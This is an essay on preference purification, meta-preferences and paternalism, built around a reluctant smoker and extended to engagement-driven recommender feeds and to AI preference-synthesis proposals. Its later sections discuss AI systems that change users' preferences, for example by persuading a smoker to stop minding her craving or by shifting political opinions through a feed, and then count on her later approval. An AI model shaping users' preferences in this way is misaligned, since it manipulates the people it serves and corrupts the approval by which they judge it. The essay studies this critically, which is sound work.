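Economists who want to help people avoid mistakes often try to work out what those people would choose if they made none. "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent", a 2016 article by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, calls this preference purification. It argues that the approach treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent sees and does. Infante and his co-authors saw no reason to believe that this inner agent exists, even though psychologists have found the distortions.

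"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" discusses a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. To find out what he really prefers, an economist might imagine him with perfect attention, reasoning and self-control. But even then he could feel more like cake when it is in front of him, without having made any error of reasoning. If so, purifying his preferences in this way doesn't tell us whether to put the cake or the fruit at the front.

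A similar objection applies to treating the smoker at breakfast as her real self. She has no craving then, but by ten in the evening she has a craving and a packet of cigarettes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would ask why either situation reveals her true preference. Bernheim and Rangel could answer that a cue makes her brain forecast more pleasure than the cigarette will give, which is a definite error. That seems a good answer for some cigarettes, but not for those she smokes after an accurate forecast.

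Lukas Beck defended purification in "The Econ Within or the Econ Above?" (2023) by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality is about how well a person reasons, while structural rationality is about whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argued that purification can rely on the structural kind, which does not require a perfect reasoner hidden inside her. An economist can take the attitudes she already has, find where they conflict, and ask what would make them coherent. The resulting preferences are then a standard for assessing her.

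This reply suits the smoker better than the cafeteria customer. The customer may not care that the display affects him, but the smoker objects to her craving, so her attitudes conflict. She could resolve the conflict by losing the craving or, like Stanovich's contented smoker John, by no longer wishing to be a non-smoker. Coherence alone doesn't favour either, so a helper has to consider which change would better fit the other things she cares about, such as her health and her children.

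### The case against paternalism

Even someone who knows which preference is better for a person may have no right to act on that knowledge. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do anything. She usually knows her circumstances better than those who want to help her, and she has more at stake. Mill also thought that people develop their judgement and character by choosing for themselves. A husband who secretly replaces his wife's cigarettes with nicotine-free ones may improve her health, but she could reasonably complain that he treats her as a child.

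Governments also know very little about each person, a problem Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman stressed in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). To correct a bias, officials would have to know how large it is, how it varies between people and how much each person already corrects for it. For example, a smoker who keeps only five cigarettes in the house may not need a tax to restrain her. Officials are prone to biases too, and both tobacco companies and campaigners lobby them.

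A tax also falls on people with no conflict at all. Suppose that a tax leads 20 of every 100 smokers to quit, each of whom gains 5, and costs each of the other 80 a total of 1. The smokers as a group gain 20. If only 15 quit, the group loses 10. Contented smokers pay either way, and a government that treats everyone who says she wants to quit as an unwilling addict will overestimate the gain. (What it does with the revenue matters too.)

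Sugden's doubts about inner agents led him to conclude more generally that economists should care about people's opportunities to get whatever they may come to want, without deciding which of their wants are authentic. On that view, a shop should sell the smoker cigarettes at ten in the evening even if she regrets them at breakfast.

These objections are strongest when nobody has asked for help. The husband who refuses to buy cigarettes on Friday is following his wife's instructions, not imposing his own idea of what is good for her. He still has to decide whether her begging cancels those instructions, because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, as the woman in labour does when she asks for an epidural. The couple could settle this beforehand by agreeing that she can cancel only with a day's notice. A state can do something similar by letting gamblers put themselves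 on a list of people whom casinos must turn away. This serves the meta-preferences of those who sign without restricting anyone else, but it doesn't help people who never get round to signing.

### A platform that means well

Social media companies rarely have instructions like these. They learn from behaviour, and usually assume that people want more of whatever keeps them watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that she wants more, while she is hoping he will move the bowl away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he would probably be right to refill it.

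In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until she has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. For each item, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

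A visit therefore has two parts. The part she values lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. After that she gets nothing from the items but can't leave until her impulsive self lets go. The chance that she sees at least one unwanted item is p, the chance that she sees at least two is p², and so on, so the expected number is p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p). Each costs her W. Her expected gain from the whole visit is

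(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, she sees nine unwanted items on average and loses 9W.

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the valued part of a visit lasts five items and is worth 5 to her.

| Chance p of moving on impulsively | Items per visit | What she gains from the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 (a visit would cost her 4) |

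As the company makes its content harder to stop watching, her visits get longer and do her less good. The company sees engagement rise until she abruptly quits. Her visits are longest when p is five sixths, and at that level she gains nothing from them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, when only p changes, the level that keeps a user longest is the level at which the user gains nothing.

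Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the company raises q by showing things that interest her for longer, she stays longer and gains more. The company can't tell the two cases apart from visit length. In the model, the company wants only to make her happy and measures its success by engagement, so greed isn't needed to explain its mistake.

Content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable to the reflective self. Suppose that v is 2 + 0.8p in the example above. She then does best when p is 0.5, where a visit lasts six items and is worth 6 to her, more than when p is 0. A company that maximized engagement would raise p to about 0.9 and keep her for between 13 and 14 items, and she would again gain nothing. But removing everything with impulsive appeal would also be a mistake.

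Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual preferences, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would want a reason for that assumption. The model also assumes that the user correctly predicts how much she will lose from a visit. If people underestimate their future urges, as Loewenstein argued, she may keep visiting long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

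### Do people do better with feeds that follow their stated wishes?

If behaviour is a poor guide, a company could ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. On average, users liked Twitter's selection very slightly more. But they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less, and those tweets tended to be angrier.

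Milli and colleagues then worked out which ten of about twenty tweets each user would have seen if her own answers had decided the ranking. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common as before. So people's stated wishes can favour their own side too, and a feed that follows them may be more comfortable without improving anyone's understanding of politics. Nobody used the simulated feed, and it drew on very few tweets per user.

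Calling these answers meta-preferences is also a stretch. A user who says she wants more tweets like this one has stated a first-order preference, perhaps in a calmer state than when she scrolls. She might say yes to celebrity gossip and still wish that she didn't enjoy it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. They came closer to objecting to their own behaviour, which they put down to feeds that favour engagement over quality. Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no such gap, so we can't infer from the study how common it is.

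Tests on live feeds are starting to appear. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day trial on a short-video platform, in which a random group of users got a feed trained partly on people's answers to satisfaction questionnaires. They reported more satisfaction than users of the ordinary feed and watched for longer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the new feed may have raised v or q and not only p. The researchers counted the extra watch time as a benefit, but a rise in p would also lengthen viewing, so the questionnaire answers are better evidence that v or q rose.

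A week may be too short to judge such changes. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, reports what happened when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group that had kept the old ranking. Bing found the opposite pattern when it deliberately made its search results worse. People worked harder to refine their searches, which could have looked like engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Both results suggest that whether people return is better evidence of a service's value to them than how much they do on each visit. This evidence is weaker where the urge is strong, because people also return to things they are addicted to.

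Asking people in more detail what they want has had modest success. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 29 per cent of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. People who stated their wishes in a structured form liked the resulting feed hardly more than the baseline. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that lets people reflect on what they are seeing while they scroll. About 49 per cent of what its users saw matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20 per cent for other participants. Its users also gave higher ratings of whether their time was well spent, but the difference could have been due to chance. They saw no less of what they had asked to avoid, though avoiding it would be the main aim for someone with an unwanted appetite for certain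 videos.

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They tested five alternative rankings that promoted posts that might reduce hostility or inform people better. Political hostility fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but users reported somewhat worse experiences and no change in well-being. Users spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X. The rankings followed other people's ideas of a good feed rather than each user's own wishes, so the experiment tested something closer to paternalism, with a benefit that may go mostly to society.

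Even a well-meant request can have unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform's campaign for a good social cause made the platform more engaging. The recommendation system learned from people's responses to the campaign and kept using that information after the campaign ended.

### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more ambitious way for software to take account of meta-preferences. His 2019 research agenda, "Synthesising a Human's Preferences into a Utility Function", starts with partial preferences, which are the limited comparisons people make in their heads. For example, a person might imagine an evening with a cigarette and one without, and like the first more. The software would collect many of these preferences, weight them and combine them into a single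 ranking for an AI system to serve. A person's meta-preferences would change the weights of the preferences they are about.

Suppose a smoker's preference for smoking has a weight of 10 and her preference for her health has a weight of 6. Without her meta-preference, the system would help her smoke. If her meta-preference takes 5 from the weight of smoking, the system will help her abstain, by 6 to 5. She might never have managed to abstain by herself, because the same meta-preference may have no effect on her at ten in the evening.

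The result depends on how the system applies the smoker's meta-preference, and we can't learn the right rule from her mind or behaviour. Suppose smoking has a weight of 10, health has a weight of 6, and her meta-preference has a strength of 3. If the system subtracts 3 from the weight of smoking, smoking still wins by 7 to 6. If it treats 3 as enough to halve that weight, health wins by 6 to 5. Armstrong accepted that his method would require choices like this and aimed for an adequate synthesis, not a uniquely correct one.

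In a 2018 paper on inferring the preferences of irrational agents, he and Sören Mindermann had already argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. A woman who smokes every night may be a competent person who likes smoking, or someone who hates it and is very bad at getting what she wants. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Software can choose between them only by adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and those assumptions are partly about values. Steiner's view that preferences are patterns others use to describe people raises a similar doubt, since different observers could reasonably find different patterns in the same smoker.

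Another objection is that the proposal could give bad ideals more power. At present, Larry's wish to lose his attraction to men may do little to change it. A system that reduced the weight of the attraction might steer him away from Ted for the rest of his life. Armstrong knew that a few simple high-level principles might erase much of what a person cares about, and he wanted the synthesis to protect against this. But any protection strong enough to preserve Larry's attraction might also preserve an addict's craving, unless the system can distinguish them by something other than their order and strength.

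### Can later endorsement be trusted?

So far we have assumed that the system serves preferences a person already has. Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Armstrong argued in a 2022 paper that AI systems will also change people's preferences, and called for research across several disciplines on which changes are acceptable. They thought meta-preferences could help answer this, because people have views about how they want to change.

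Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the problem with a formal model in which a system's actions can change the preferences by which we judge it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that existing methods favour preferences from different moments in a person's life. Systems that learn by watching people favour the preferences those people started with. Systems trained on people's feedback favour what people think after using them, and recommender systems favour immediate engagement.

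Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have. If helping a smoker quit is worth 3 by her preferences when she is calm and −5 by her preferences during a craving, the rule forbids it, because it is worse than doing nothing by the second set. The rule would also forbid selling her cigarettes if that were a loss by her calm preferences. Doing nothing is always allowed, so the rule protects people from manipulation but leaves the unwilling addict without help.

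Kanwal and Tran propose judging what a system does by whether the person endorses it afterwards. Their test uses her preferences at the end of some period and measures how much she then regrets what happened because a better course was readily available. The system passes if that regret is below some limit. The result depends on when the period ends. A smoker might condemn her treatment on the third day without cigarettes and be grateful for it after a year. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and mention judging over a longer period as an alternative.

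A system could also pass by changing the preferences of the person judging it. The smoker could end up satisfied whether it helped her lose her craving or persuaded her to stop minding it. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. The system must not create too much conflict among her preferences, change them too far or too fast compared with some baseline, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

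These conditions don't fully solve the smoker's problem. Persuading her to accept the craving would reduce her inner conflict as much as curing it would. Persuasion may also be the smaller change if her craving is strong and her wish to lose it is mild, so a limit on influence could permit the persuasion and forbid the cure. And the system could persuade her by talking about living for today, without saying anything false. Kanwal and Tran also want the system to improve her well-being, which would usually favour the cure, but then the choice depends mostly on the judgement about well-being. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for addiction, where someone may need help to regain control. They have not yet tested their framework on people.

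An older argument shows why others can't simply follow either a person's earlier preferences or their later ones. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. Paul rates each life from 0 to 1, where 1 is being a successful artist and 0 is being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes. He rates his present life at 0.8, meaning he would accept it in place of a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He rates being a banker at only 0.3, but if he became one, he would rate that life at 1.

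If we judge by the banker's preferences, we ignore Paul's present interest in what sort of person he becomes, but if we judge by the artist's, we may tell a delighted banker that his life is going badly. Voorhoeve concluded that preferences alone probably can't provide a satisfactory measure of welfare, and suggested using a list of goods that people with very different outlooks recognise as valuable. That list would presumably include the smoker's health, which she has reason to want whether she smokes contentedly or reluctantly.

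The worry about later endorsement is greater when a system has helped to form that endorsement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased people's engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. The experiment wasn't about whether people endorsed their feeds, but it shows that a feed can change some of the opinions they might use to judge it. A user who says after seven weeks that her feed shows her what matters may be right, but her view of what matters may also have come from the feed.

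Rejecting every endorsement that an AI system has influenced would be too strict. A user's later gratitude, like that of the smoker whom guards kept from cigarettes for a year, is more credible if the user would have welcomed the change beforehand. Designers could therefore ask people, before they start using a system, which changes in themselves they would welcome. Researchers could have a randomly chosen group of users stop for a month and then ask whether they want to go back, since the system would have less influence on their answers by then. They could also show people who have never used the system how its users have changed, and ask whether they would welcome the same changes.

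Agreement between the earlier and later answers would be good evidence that a system had served someone well. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because people sometimes learn to love things they had no wish to love, and Paul might be better off as a banker. But if a smoker says in January that she wants to lose her craving, and says in June, after months of conversation with a system, that she no longer minds it, the system's designers have a reason to look at what it told her.
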